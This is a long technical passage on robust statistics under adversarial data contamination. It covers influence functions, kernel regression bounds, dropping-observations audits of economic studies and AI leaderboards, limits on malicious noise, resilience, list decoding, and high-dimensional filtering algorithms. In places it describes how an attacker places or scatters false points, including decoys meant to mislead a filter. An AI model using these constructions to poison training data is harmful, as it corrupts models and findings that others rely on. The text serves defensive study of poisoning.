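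The influence is a product of the features and the prediction error, so an attacker can make it large through either. For example, consider a model with one standard normal feature and a true slope of 2 through the origin. If 1 per cent of the data sit at x = 10, y = 0, each of these points has a prediction error of −20 and an influence of −200, which suggests that the slope will fall from 2 to 0. It actually falls to 0.995, about half its true value. The influence function overstates the damage because the distant points also add to H, and a derivative at ε = 0 leaves out this effect.

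Huber's loss limits only one of the factors, the pull of a wrong y, and a distant x still multiplies that pull. If the attacker moves the false points to x = 1,000 and keeps y at 0, their pull outweighs the greatest pull that the other 99 per cent can exert. The fitted line then has to pass almost exactly through the false points, so its slope falls to nearly zero. The attacker can produce any slope by choosing a different y. The remedy, which Loh describes, is to also give less weight to examples with extreme features, so that the product of weight and features stays bounded.

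### Kernel methods and the price of learning everything

Kernel methods predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a measure of similarity, the kernel k(x, x′), in place of the features. The learner minimises the average loss plus λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ measures the complexity of the function f. In *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, Christmann and Steinwart (2007) found that whether such a method has bounded influence depends on the loss and the kernel.

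A loss with bounded slope, such as Huber's or the logistic loss, limits the effect of a wrong y, and a bounded kernel limits the effect of an extreme x. Both effects make least squares fragile. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), never exceeds 1, however extreme the inputs, while polynomial kernels grow without limit.

One of their inequalities yields an explicit bound for any ε. Write Φ(x) for the kernel's representation of the input x, and h for the slope of the loss at the clean fit. For any two distributions P and P′, the fitted functions satisfy

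‖f_P − f_P′‖ ≤ (1/λ)·‖E_P[hΦ] − E_P′[hΦ]‖.

If P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ, the difference on the right is ε times the difference between an average over P and an average over Q. If the slope and the kernel are both at most 1, each average has length at most 1, so ‖f_P − f_P′‖ ≤ 2ε/λ. The same bound holds for the change in the prediction at every input, because |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ for such a kernel. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, no prediction moves by more than 0.2. This is much stronger than a bound on average loss, because it means a classifier of this type cannot change its answer on any input whose score is further than 0.2 from zero.

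The λ in the denominator is a limitation. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, use "support vector machine" for this whole family of methods. They proved that these methods are qualitatively robust for every fixed λ if the loss is continuous and convex with bounded slope and the kernel is continuous and bounded. Their theorem excludes least squares, which typically conflicts with robustness when inputs and outputs are unbounded. They also showed that qualitative robustness fails under extremely mild conditions if λ shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

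Developers have a reason to shrink λ as the dataset grows, because a fixed penalty holds the model back from complicated functions however much data support them. A method is universally consistent if its risk approaches the lowest achievable value whatever the distribution of the data. Every proof of universal consistency that Hable and Christmann knew of lets λ go to zero. In Christmann and Steinwart's consistency theorem, for example, λ must go to zero, but more slowly than 1/√n, when the loss grows linearly. If λ = n^(−1/4), it falls from 0.1 at 10,000 examples to 0.01 at 100 million. At ε = 1%, the bound on the change in a prediction then rises from 0.2 to 2, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows, even if the share of bad data stays the same.

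The conflict does not depend much on kernels. A learner that is consistent for every distribution ends up with the best function for whatever distribution its data come from, including a contaminated one. Two very close distributions can have quite different best functions, for instance if a small amount of false data fills a region where clean inputs are rare. Christmann and Steinwart's claim that bounded influence and consistency can both hold remains true, because their influence function is bounded at each λ, although the bound changes as λ falls.

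### Findings that depend on a handful of observations

Economists have used influence functions to audit published results. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how few observations one has to drop to overturn a study's conclusion. Trying every subset is infeasible because there are about 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 observations out of 10,000. They instead compute each observation's influence on the result, sort the list, and drop the observations that most support the conclusion. Rerunning the regression once without them shows whether the conclusion is reversed.

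One of their cases was a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original estimate of the effect on business profits was negative and not statistically significant. Dropping one household made it positive, and dropping 15, fewer than one in a thousand, made it positive and significant. The change of sign is less surprising because the original estimate was not significant, but dropping the 15 households could have changed the study's conclusion. In several other influential papers, dropping less than 1 per cent of the sample overturned the main finding, though some results survived.

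Standard errors do not measure how much an estimate changes when a small share of the data is removed. Suppose the influences of the observations are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The standard error is s/√n, and dropping the 1 per cent of observations with the highest influence lowers the estimate by about 0.027s. With 10,000 observations that is 2.7 standard errors, enough to reverse the sign of many statistically significant results. With a million observations it is 27 standard errors. A larger sample reduces the standard error but not the change caused by removing a fixed share of the data, so the estimate of a small effect in noisy data remains fragile at any sample size, even if the data and the model are sound.

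Broderick and colleagues worried that samples differ from the population of interest in ways that are not random. How much their finding matters therefore depends on how far, and in what direction, one thinks a sample might depart from that population, even if no accident would remove exactly the most helpful 1 per cent of the data. The worst case is clearly the right one to examine for deliberate tampering.

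The method can show that a result is fragile, but it cannot prove that a result is stable, because it may have missed a smaller set. Influences do not add up when the dropped observations affect one another's leverage. Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, gave algorithms that can certify both fragility and stability for regressions with few variables. On a dataset of Boston house prices, they found some analyses up to three times more fragile than the greedy method had suggested, and certified others as stable even if most of the data were dropped. Ittai Rubinstein and Samuel Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, extended such certificates to economic datasets with hundreds of variables and tens of thousands of observations.

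AI leaderboards have the same weakness. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang and colleagues (2025) audited rankings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Removing a tiny share of the votes was enough to change which model came first on Chatbot Arena, a popular site that ranks models this way.

### How far to trust influence estimates for neural networks

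The formula −H⁻¹∇ℓ assumes that training reaches a minimum, that the minimum is unique, and that H is invertible. Neural networks tend to violate all three assumptions. Training usually stops early, many different parameter settings fit about equally well, and H has many flat directions, so it has no inverse unless a penalty is added. H also has one row per model parameter, so in practice researchers can only approximate it.

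*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, 2017) made the method popular in machine learning despite these problems. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi, 2020) then compared its estimates with the results of actual retraining, and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Juhan Bae and colleagues, 2022) explained much of the discrepancy. For a neural network, the usual estimates approximate the effect of continuing from the trained model with an example down-weighted and a penalty for moving away from that model. They are poor predictions of how the model would have turned out if the example had never been in the training data.

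*MAGIC*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, closes part of the gap. Its method avoids the Hessian and differentiates through the entire training run, with the initial parameters and data order held fixed. Its predictions of how outputs change when a small share of the training data is removed agree almost perfectly with retraining, while those of earlier methods often correlated only weakly. However, the method needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each output of interest, so it cannot be used to check every possible input of a large model.

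Holding the random choices constant also makes the problem easier than the one a developer faces, because two runs on the same data give different models, and the effect of one example can be smaller than the difference between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) therefore study how the data affect the distribution of trained models. They found that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach, without assuming that the loss is convex, which may explain why the estimates have been useful where the original derivation does not apply.

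Even an exact derivative describes only small changes around the data the developer has. It can rank the examples in a training set by their effect on a given output, but it is much less suited to ruling out an attack, because an attacker can add many coordinated examples of a type that the set does not yet contain. In the regression above, 1 per cent of such points was enough to make the straight-line estimate wrong by half the true slope.

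## How stable an estimator can be, and why assumptions decide it

Huber's estimator and the median keep the effect of contamination small when the clean data follow a bell curve, but no estimator can remove it entirely. The smallest error any estimator can guarantee depends on what the statistician can assume about the clean data, and no guarantee is possible without assumptions.

### One dataset, two explanations

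Suppose that X and Y are two possible clean distributions and that their means differ by g. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* sets out an argument that limits every estimator at once:

1. The statistician cannot rule out X or Y in advance.
2. An adversary can corrupt either of them into the same distribution Z.
3. The estimator sees only data from Z, so it behaves in the same way whichever of the two was clean.
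4. No number is closer than g/2 to both of two means that lie g apart.

Every estimator therefore errs by at least g/2 on X or on Y. If the estimator uses randomness, the probability of an error that large is at least 1/2 on X or on Y. More data does not help, because it only gives more precise information about Z.

How close X and Y have to be depends on the adversary. An adversary that can both add and remove points can make Z an equal mixture of X and Y. In total variation distance, Z is then half as far from each of them as they are from each other, so the argument applies whenever X and Y are within 2ε. If the adversary can only add points, as in Huber's model, X and Y have to be within ε/(1 − ε), and if it can only remove them, within ε. These thresholds are exact, because when X and Y are further apart, a statistician can tell them apart by counting how often the event whose probability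 differs most between them occurs in the data.

The argument also limits how stable an estimator can be if it is right on clean data. Such an estimator gives answers g apart for X and Y, so its answer for Z must differ from at least one of them by g/2 or more.

### Half the data, or one per cent with no assumptions

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so at ε = 1/2 any two distributions are within 2ε of each other. An adversary who controls half the data can mix children's heights into a sample of adults, or adults' heights into a sample of children, and produce the same dataset either way. This limit applies to every estimator and to any quantity that differs between X and Y, whereas the earlier limit of one half on the breakdown point applied only to estimates that shift along with the data.

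If the statistician assumes nothing about the clean data, no estimator of the mean can guarantee a limit on its error, even with only 1 per cent contamination. For example, everyone in one town might earn £30,000, while in another town 99 per cent of people earn £30,000 and 1 per cent earn £3 million. An adversary can make the first town's data look exactly like the second's by adding false records that make up 1 per cent of the total. The true averages are £30,000 and £59,700, so any estimate is wrong by at least £14,850 for one of the towns. This minimum error grows without limit as the top income rises.

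Hopkins and colleagues describe the opposite extreme. If the statistician knows that all the clean values are identical, the most common value in the data is exactly right for any ε below one half. Realistic assumptions lie between these extremes.

### Bell curves and bounded variance

Two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres g apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(g/2) − 1, or about 0.4g when g is small. Setting this equal to 2ε gives the error that no estimator can avoid:

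g/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) ≈ 2.5ε.

At ε = 0.01 this is 0.025 standard deviations, or 0.18 cm for the heights. The median attains this bound. A strong adversary who replaces a fraction ε of a large sample can push the median no further than the point below which a fraction 1/2 + ε of the clean data lie. For a bell curve, that point is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) standard deviations from the centre. In Huber's model, the threshold ε/(1 − ε) gives g/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which is the median's maximum bias. So for large samples from a bell curve, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

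Now suppose the statistician knows only that the standard deviation is at most 1. Hopkins and colleagues compare a distribution that puts all its mass at 0 with one that puts 1 − ε at 0 and ε at 1/√ε. The second has mean ε · (1/√ε) = √ε and variance 1 − ε. The two differ in only a fraction ε of their mass, so an adversary who adds points can make the first look like the second, and every estimator of the mean errs by at least √ε/2 on one of them. An adversary who can also remove points can make the two indistinguishable even when the second puts 2ε of its mass at 1/√(2ε), which raises the unavoidable error to about 0.71√ε.

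At ε = 0.01, the unavoidable error is 0.025 standard deviations if the clean data follow a bell curve and 0.071 if we know only a bound on their variance, a ratio of about three. At ε = 0.0001, the errors are 0.00025 and 0.0071, a ratio of about 28. Removing 99 per cent of the contamination therefore reduces the unavoidable error by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second.

Assumptions of intermediate strength give intermediate error rates. If the average of |x − μ|ᵏ is at most 1, the best possible error is on the order of ε^(1−1/k), which is √ε for k = 2, ε^(3/4) for k = 4, and close to ε for large k. For log-concave distributions, which include the bell curve and have tails that fall off at least exponentially, the best possible error is on the order of ε log(1/ε).

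The median estimates the mean of a bell curve well because the curve is symmetric. Waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes have a median of 6.9 minutes, so the median misses the mean by 31 per cent of a standard deviation even on clean data. A trimmed mean does better. If it discards a suitable share of the data at each end, somewhat above ε, its error is of the best possible order under each of these moment assumptions.

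### The limit on malicious noise

The same argument applies to classifiers. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much malicious noise a learner can tolerate while keeping its error rate below a target ε_acc. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a short version of their proof.

Take two candidate rules that agree on an input u and disagree on an input v. Suppose that clean inputs are u with probability 1 − ε_acc and v with probability ε_acc. A classifier that gets v wrong has an error rate of at least ε_acc, which is too high. Whenever the adversary has the chance to corrupt an example, it supplies v with the wrong label. The learner then sees v with the right label with probability (1 − ε)ε_acc and with the wrong label with probability ε. These are equal when

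ε = ε_acc / (1 + ε_acc),

and at that point the learner has no way to tell which rule is right.

For a target error rate of 10 per cent, the limit on contamination is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. Out of 1,100 examples, the adversary corrupts about 100, and the 1,000 honest ones include about 100 copies of v. The learner therefore sees v about 200 times, half the time with each label. Equivalently, a contamination fraction ε makes an error rate of ε/(1 − ε) unavoidable, the same threshold as in Huber's model. Blanc and colleagues note that the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error under nasty noise too.

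This is a mild limit on average error, about 1 per cent at ε = 1%. Kearns and Li also showed that, with enough examples, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples meets the target error ε_acc whenever ε is below ε_acc/4, so 1 per cent of malicious noise need not push the error much above 4 per cent. But in the construction, all the unavoidable error falls on v, which is what a targeted attacker would want.

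Learning gets expensive close to the limit. If the noise rate is Δ below it, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the learner needs at least of the order of

ε_acc/Δ² + d_VC/Δ

examples, where d_VC, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For a 10 per cent target, moving from one percentage point below the limit to a tenth of a point raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

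Learners that see only positive examples tolerate much less contamination. For rules that require several of n yes-or-no features to have particular values, Kearns and Li's limit is ε_acc/(n − 1), where ε_acc is the target error. With 100 features and a target error of 10 per cent, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. It is this low because the error the learner is allowed is spread over many rare inputs, and the adversary only has to supply one false input as often as each of the genuine ones occurs.

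Random mistakes in the labels are far easier to withstand. Angluin and Laird observed in 1988 that if each label flips independently with probability ε, a rule with true error R disagrees with a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)R of the labels. At ε = 40%, a perfect rule disagrees with 40 per cent of the labels and a rule with 10 per cent error disagrees with 42 per cent, so a large enough sample shows which rule is better. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* gives a sufficient sample size for a finite set of rules, which grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)² and is 25 times larger at 40 per cent noise than with no noise. A learner with a target error of 10 per cent can therefore tolerate a random label error rate of 40 per cent but not a malicious error rate of 9.1 per cent. This is because random errors leave the right label in the majority at every input, while a malicious adversary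 can concentrate all its errors on one rare input.

The proof also relies on a convenient distribution of inputs, one that puts all the disagreement at a single point. Restricting the distribution can help. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists algorithms for linear classifiers that tolerate higher rates of malicious noise when the inputs follow, for example, a uniform or log-concave distribution.

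### Resilience

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) identifies a single property that covers most of these cases. A set of points is (σ, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has a mean within σ of μ. Heights that follow the bell curve are (1.4 cm, 10%)-resilient, by the earlier calculation for a survey that misses the tallest tenth of people.

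The following estimator works if the clean data are resilient. Suppose the contaminated dataset has n points, of which (1 − ε)n form the clean set S, and S is (σ, ε/(1 − ε))-resilient around the true mean μ.

1. Search for any set S′ of (1 − ε)n points that is resilient to the same degree around some point μ′, and answer μ′. At least one such set exists, because S is one.
2. S and S′ each leave out εn points, so they have at least (1 − 2ε)n points in common. That is all but a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of each set.
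3. Because S is resilient, the mean of the common points is within σ of μ. Because S′ is resilient, the same mean is within σ of μ′.
4. So μ and μ′ are at most 2σ apart.

With 1,000 points and ε = 0.01, S and S′ have 990 points each and share at least 980. The estimator does not have to identify the false points. S′ may contain all ten of them, as long as they barely move its mean and so do little harm. An adversary who replaces points also deletes clean ones, but the rest of a resilient set is still resilient, though to a smaller share of further deletions.

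A bound on the variance implies resilience. If the standard deviation is at most 1, a fraction ε of the points can lie at most about 1/√ε from the mean on average, because points any further away would push the variance above 1. Deleting them therefore moves the mean by at most about ε · (1/√ε) = √ε. This limits the estimator's error to about 2√ε. At ε = 0.01 that is 0.2, compared with an unavoidable error of 0.07.

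Some property of this kind is also necessary. Suppose removing a fraction 2ε of a clean distribution can shift its mean by η. The original distribution and the one that remains are within 2ε of each other, so if the statistician cannot rule out either, no estimator can guarantee an error below η/2. How stable an estimate of the mean can be therefore depends, up to constant factors, on how far removing a small share of the clean data can shift the mean.

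The proof also works when each data point is a list of measurements, with distance replacing the absolute difference, and the bound of 2σ does not depend on the length of the list. But there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 990 points out of 1,000, so practical algorithms must avoid checking them all.

### Who vouches for the assumptions?

A statistician cannot confirm from contaminated data alone that the clean data were well behaved. Suppose that 99 per cent of a dataset lies at 0 and 1 per cent at 10. All of it may be genuine, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, or every clean value may be 0 and the rest false. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* includes an exercise on this kind of ambiguity, which shows that a statistician who knows neither the contaminated fraction ε nor a bound σ on the standard deviation cannot achieve an error of order σ√ε. The permitted error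 is zero under both explanations, because ε is zero in the first and σ is zero in the second, but the means differ, so no estimate can be exact for both. Knowing σ alone is enough, because the statistician can trim both ends of the data until the variance of what remains is plausible, but σ has to come from a source other than the contaminated data.

Assumptions about the amount of contamination and the tails of the genuine data are hard to justify for data scraped from the web. The collector does not know how much of the material attackers have planted. Many natural quantities, such as incomes or the popularity of websites, also have heavy tails, so a few genuine extremes account for much of the mean. For example, a trimmed mean of household wealth leaves out the richest households, even though their data are genuine and they own a large share of the total.

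One option is to estimate something less fragile, such as the median. In large samples with ε = 1%, the median of the contaminated incomes lies between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the clean ones, whatever their distribution. The median is useful for describing a typical household, though not for predicting tax revenue. Sometimes the format of the data limits how far the mean can move. If exam scores run from 0 to 100, replacing 1% of them cannot move the average by more than one point. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that such bounds weaken as the number of measurements per example grows. Two images with 10,000 pixel values each, all between 0 and 1, can be 100 units apart in Euclidean distance.

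Robust estimators are also useful when nobody has tampered with the data but its distribution has heavy tails. If the distribution has standard deviation σ, the ordinary mean of n draws can be off by about σ/√(nδ) with probability δ, while a suitable trimmed mean stays within about σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.001, ignoring constants, these errors are 32σ/√n for the ordinary mean and 2.6σ/√n for the trimmed mean.

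The statistician can also look for information outside the contaminated data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies learners that have a large untrusted dataset, such as crowdsourced data or readings from unreliable sensors, and a few carefully checked examples. A trusted sample can show whether the points at 10 are genuine, but it has to be large enough to contain some of them. If they make up 1 per cent of the clean data, a trusted sample of 100 misses them all 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 misses them all 5 per cent of the time.

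When the task is to estimate a single number, 300 trusted values make the untrusted data almost redundant. Their mean has a standard error of 0.058 standard deviations, already below the unavoidable error of 0.071 for the contaminated data. With many measurements per example, the trusted mean is much less accurate. If each example consists of 10,000 independent measurements, the mean of 300 trusted examples is typically 5.8 standard deviations from the true mean, while the resilience argument gives a bound of about 0.2 for a large dataset with 1 per cent contamination. The trusted examples are then more useful for choosing between candidate answers than for producing one.

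### When most of the data are bad

When half the data are a shifted copy of the clean half, nobody can tell which half is clean, but only two answers are plausible. List-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, lets the estimator return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth.

Steinhardt and colleagues extended the overlap argument to this case. Their estimator collects disjoint sets, each at least half as large as the clean set and resilient around its own centre, until it can find no more. It finds at most 2/(1 − ε) sets, or 20 at ε = 0.9. Together they must contain more than half of the clean points, because otherwise the remaining clean points would form another such set. At least one set therefore shares a reasonable number of points with the clean data. Resilience also limits how far the mean of a small subset can be from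 the centre, though more loosely, because removing a small subset with a distant mean would shift the mean of the rest. The centre of the overlapping set is therefore near the true mean.

With bounded variance, Charikar and colleagues obtain an error of about σ/√(1 − ε), ignoring logarithms. At ε = 0.9 this is about 3.2 standard deviations. Whether that counts as "near" the mean depends on how far from it clean points typically lie. The error is useless for heights, where it equals 22 cm, but small for examples with 10,000 measurements, where a typical clean point lies 100 standard deviations from the mean.

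Longer lists can give more accurate answers. For bell-curve data with the same known spread in every direction, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that an error of r standard deviations requires a list whose length is exponential in

ln²(1/(1 − ε)) / r²,

and that such a list is also long enough, however many measurements each example has. Halving r quadruples the exponent, so if 100 candidates were enough before, the formula gives 100 million. Their algorithm also needs a running time that is exponential in roughly the length of the list.

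The statistician can then use a trusted sample to pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues expect about log m trusted examples to be enough to choose among m candidates, and Hopkins and colleagues remark that even one may be enough. To choose between two candidates, the statistician only needs to know which one the example is closer to along the line that joins them, and the noise in that direction is just one standard deviation. The same example would be a poor estimate of a mean with 10,000 components, because the noise in all of them adds up.

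In this setting the trusted sample also defines what "clean" means. If a collection of web text contains equal amounts of ten languages and the checked examples are all in Finnish, the learner will treat the other nine languages as contamination, with ε = 0.9, although nobody planted them. Charikar and colleagues use this to learn mixtures of distributions, treating each component in turn as the clean data and the others as contamination.

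## Filtering corrupted points in high dimensions

Searching for a resilient subset gives an error that does not depend on how many measurements each example has, but the search takes far too long. According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, for several decades statisticians had only heuristics without guarantees, methods whose error grew with the number of measurements, and methods whose running time grew exponentially with that number. In 2016 two groups independently published fast algorithms that remove all or nearly all of this growth in error. Both groups' algorithms look for directions in which the data vary more than clean data could.

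Below, d is the dimension, the number of measurements per example. Unless stated otherwise, the clean data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and distances are in units of that standard deviation.

### Why removing distant points fails

The squared distance of a clean point from the mean is the sum of d squared deviations, each of which averages 1, so the distance is about √d. With d = 10,000 measurements, the distance is about 100, and more than 99 per cent of clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the mean.

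A developer who removes every point further away than 102 will therefore keep a false point at a distance of 100. Hopkins and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. The attacker puts all the false points at a distance of about √d in the same direction, which moves the mean by ε√d. With ε = 1% and 10,000 measurements, the mean moves by one standard deviation, 40 times the unavoidable error of 0.025. The clean points are just as far out, but they lie in different directions, so their effects on the mean cancel. If the attacker spreads the shift evenly, each false point is only one standard deviation too high on every measurement, so no single measurement looks odd.

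False points are easy to spot if they all sit in one place, but the attacker can scatter them. Suppose they come from the same bell curve as the clean data, but with its centre moved 10 away from the true mean. Their typical distance from the true mean is then √(10,000 + 100), or 100.5, which is well within the normal range, and they are as far from one another as clean points are. They can't be identified from any single distance, but if they make up 1 per cent of the data, they move the mean by 0.1, which is still four times the unavoidable error.

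### Medians in many dimensions

Another simple method is to take the median of each measurement separately. If the attacker adds 1 per cent of points that are too high on every measurement, each median moves by 0.0127. Across 10,000 measurements, the combined error is 0.0127 × √10,000, or about 1.27, which is slightly larger than the error of the mean after distant points are removed. Removing distant points before taking the medians would not help, because a false value above the median has the same effect however far above it lies.

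The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, has the same weakness. Each data point pulls on it with equal force, however far away it is. If the false points all lie in one direction, their combined force is ε. When the estimate moves a distance t in that direction, the clean points pull it back with a force of only about t/√d, because they are so far away that a small move barely changes the angles at which they pull. The forces balance at t ≈ ε√d, which is again about 1 in the example. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that the error of the geometric median grows at this rate.

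Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any flat cut through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. For a large sample from a normal distribution, its error is of order ε, whatever the dimension. The coordinate-wise median is accurate along each of the d axes, but in the example its small errors along the axes combine into an error along the diagonal that is √d times larger. Tukey's median is close to the ordinary median along every direction, including the direction of its own error. The size of the error along that direction is its full length, so no factor of √d arises.

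The coordinate-wise median has a higher breakdown point than Tukey's median. Its breakdown point is 1/2, while *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives 1/3 for Tukey's median when the attacker adds points to bell-curve data in two or more dimensions. But the breakdown point only measures how much contamination it takes to make the error arbitrarily large, so an error of 1.27 does not count as breakdown.

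Tukey's median is NP-hard to compute, so almost certainly no fast algorithm works for every dataset. The textbook describes a related estimator that takes medians along a finite set of directions and looks for a point that agrees with all the medians. It needs only about d/ε² examples, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. At 2ᵈ directions, examples with 10,000 measurements each would require about 10³⁰¹⁰ directions. Huber wrote that such estimators "break down by failing to give a timely answer".

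### The filter, step by step

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, introduced the filter, which checks only one direction at a time:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, a d × d table that gives the variance of the data along any direction.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance. This is a standard computation, the first step of principal component analysis.
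3. If the variance along it is no greater than clean data could plausibly have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction, so that each becomes a single number, and remove the points whose numbers are too far from the mean.
5. Return to step 1 with the remaining points.

An attacker who knows the algorithm may try to mislead it. Lai and colleagues point out that the direction of greatest variance need not be the direction in which the mean has moved. In a dataset with 10,000 measurements per example, 1 per cent contamination and enough examples to make sampling error negligible, the attacker could use a tenth of the false points as decoys. Half of them sit at +100 and half at −100 along some direction u, so they inflate the variance without moving the mean. The other false points, 0.9 per cent of the data, sit 30 away along a perpendicular direction w,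 with enough scatter in the remaining directions to bring their distance from the mean to 100. They move the mean by 0.27. The filter then proceeds as follows:

- **Round 1.** The variance is about 11 along u, 9 along w and 1 in all other directions. Along u, the clean points lie within about 6 of the mean and the decoys at 100 on either side, so the filter removes the decoys. The mean is still off by 0.27.
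- **Round 2.** The greatest variance is now 9, along w. The remaining false points are almost 30 from the mean along w, and the filter removes them.
- **Round 3.** The variance is about 1 in every direction. The filter stops and returns the mean of the clean points.

The decoys add one round of filtering. They cannot help the attacker for long, because they must lie far out along a direction to inflate the variance along it.

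### Small variance guarantees a small error

Two lemmas show why the filter works. According to one, the mean is accurate if the variance is small in every direction, even if corrupted points remain.

Suppose that a share ε of the remaining points is false, and that their mean is a distance D from the mean of the clean points. They move the overall mean by εD. The gap between the two groups also adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line that joins their means. If the filter has stopped because no direction has a variance above V, this contribution cannot exceed V, so

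εD ≤ √(εV / (1 − ε)).

The error bound for filtering does not depend on the dimension. Corrupted points can move the mean far only if they lie far out in a shared direction, and this increases the variance in that direction in proportion to the square of their distance.

If the statistician knows only that the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) stops at V = 9. With ε = 1%, the false points can then move the mean by at most 0.30. Losing some clean points adds an error of order √ε, by resilience. The total error is also of order √ε, the best possible under this assumption, up to a constant factor.

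For a bell curve whose variance is known to be 1, the filter can be much stricter. Clean points account for nearly all the variance the filter allows, so false points can add only a little. The bound then has, in place of V, the permitted excess over 1 plus the amount by which an adversary can lower the variance by deleting clean points. Both are of order ε ln(1/ε), which gives an error of order ε√ln(1/ε).

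### Each round removes mostly false points

The other lemma shows that the filter does not remove too much clean data. The proof is easiest when the clean data is known only to have a variance of at most 1. In that case the filter sets its cut-off at random, so that a point's chance of removal is proportional to its squared deviation from the mean along the chosen direction. The filter always removes the furthest point, so the process must end.

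The variance is the average squared deviation. Suppose it is 9 and ε is 1%. The clean points contribute about 1 through their own spread, and at most about 0.1 more because the false points have moved the mean from which the filter measures. The false points must contribute the remaining 7.9. The filter removes each point with probability proportional to its squared deviation, so on average at least seven of every eight points it removes are false. At a higher variance, the proportion is higher.

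Because the data contain only εn corrupted points, the filter would run out of them to remove before it removed many clean ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it removes of order εn points in total. By resilience, removing so few clean points does little harm.

When the clean data follow a bell curve, the filter chooses its cut-off from the known shape of the tails instead of at random. It looks for a distance beyond which there are about four times as many points as the clean data could account for, and removes every point beyond it. At most about a quarter of the removed points are therefore clean. Such a distance exists whenever the variance is too high, because without one there would be too few false points far enough out to produce the excess variance.

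To reach its error bound on normally distributed data, the filter still needs on the order of d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 100 million for 10,000 measurements per example and ε = 1%. The statistician would need most of them even without an attacker, since the mean of n clean points has an error of about √(d/n). When the covariance is unknown, the statistician must first estimate it robustly. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this by extending the filter to look for excess variance in products of pairs of measurements. This takes on the order of d²/ε² examples, or 10¹² in the same case, and few datasets are that large.

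### Halving the dimension

The algorithm of Lai and colleagues first removes points that are clearly too far away. The remaining false points all lie within a distance of order √d, so they can add a total variance of at most order εd across all d directions. They therefore cannot add much more than ε in most directions.

The algorithm therefore splits the space in two. In the half with the lower variances, the ordinary mean has an error of order ε. In the half with the higher variances, the algorithm repeats the procedure until only one direction is left, where it can use the median. With 10,000 measurements per example, this takes about 13 halvings. The errors from different stages are perpendicular, so their squares add, and the total error is about √13 times the error of one stage. For normally distributed data in d dimensions, the error is of order ε√(ln d), which still grows with the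 dimension but far more slowly than ε√d. Lai and colleagues report that their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 examples with 500 measurements each.

### The filter in practice

Huber complained in 1997 that proving an estimator tolerates many errors does not provide a version that anyone could run on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Diakonikolas and colleagues took up this challenge in their 2017 experiments, which they ran on a laptop.

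The experiments on estimating the mean used 100 to 400 measurements per example, 10 per cent false points and up to 400,000 examples. They compared the filter with the ordinary mean, the removal of distant points, the geometric median, a method based on random subsets of the data, and the algorithm of Lai and colleagues. The errors of the first four alternatives grew with the dimension. Lai and colleagues' algorithm did much better, and the filter did best, with an error almost identical to that of the mean of the clean points alone. In the experiments on estimating covariances, with 5 per cent false points, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai and colleagues' algorithm.

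With 10 per cent of added points, a worst-case attacker can force any estimator into an error of 0.14. The excess error in these experiments was near zero, so the false points were far from the worst possible. The experimenters drew them from fixed distributions and did not optimise them against the filter. The experiments show that the filter handles contamination that defeats simpler methods, but the guarantee against a worst-case attacker comes from the proof.

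The proof does not fully apply to the program. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the theory often removed no points because its thresholds were too conservative. They added a search that adjusts the threshold until the filter discards between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of corrupted points. This works well if the user has a good estimate of ε.

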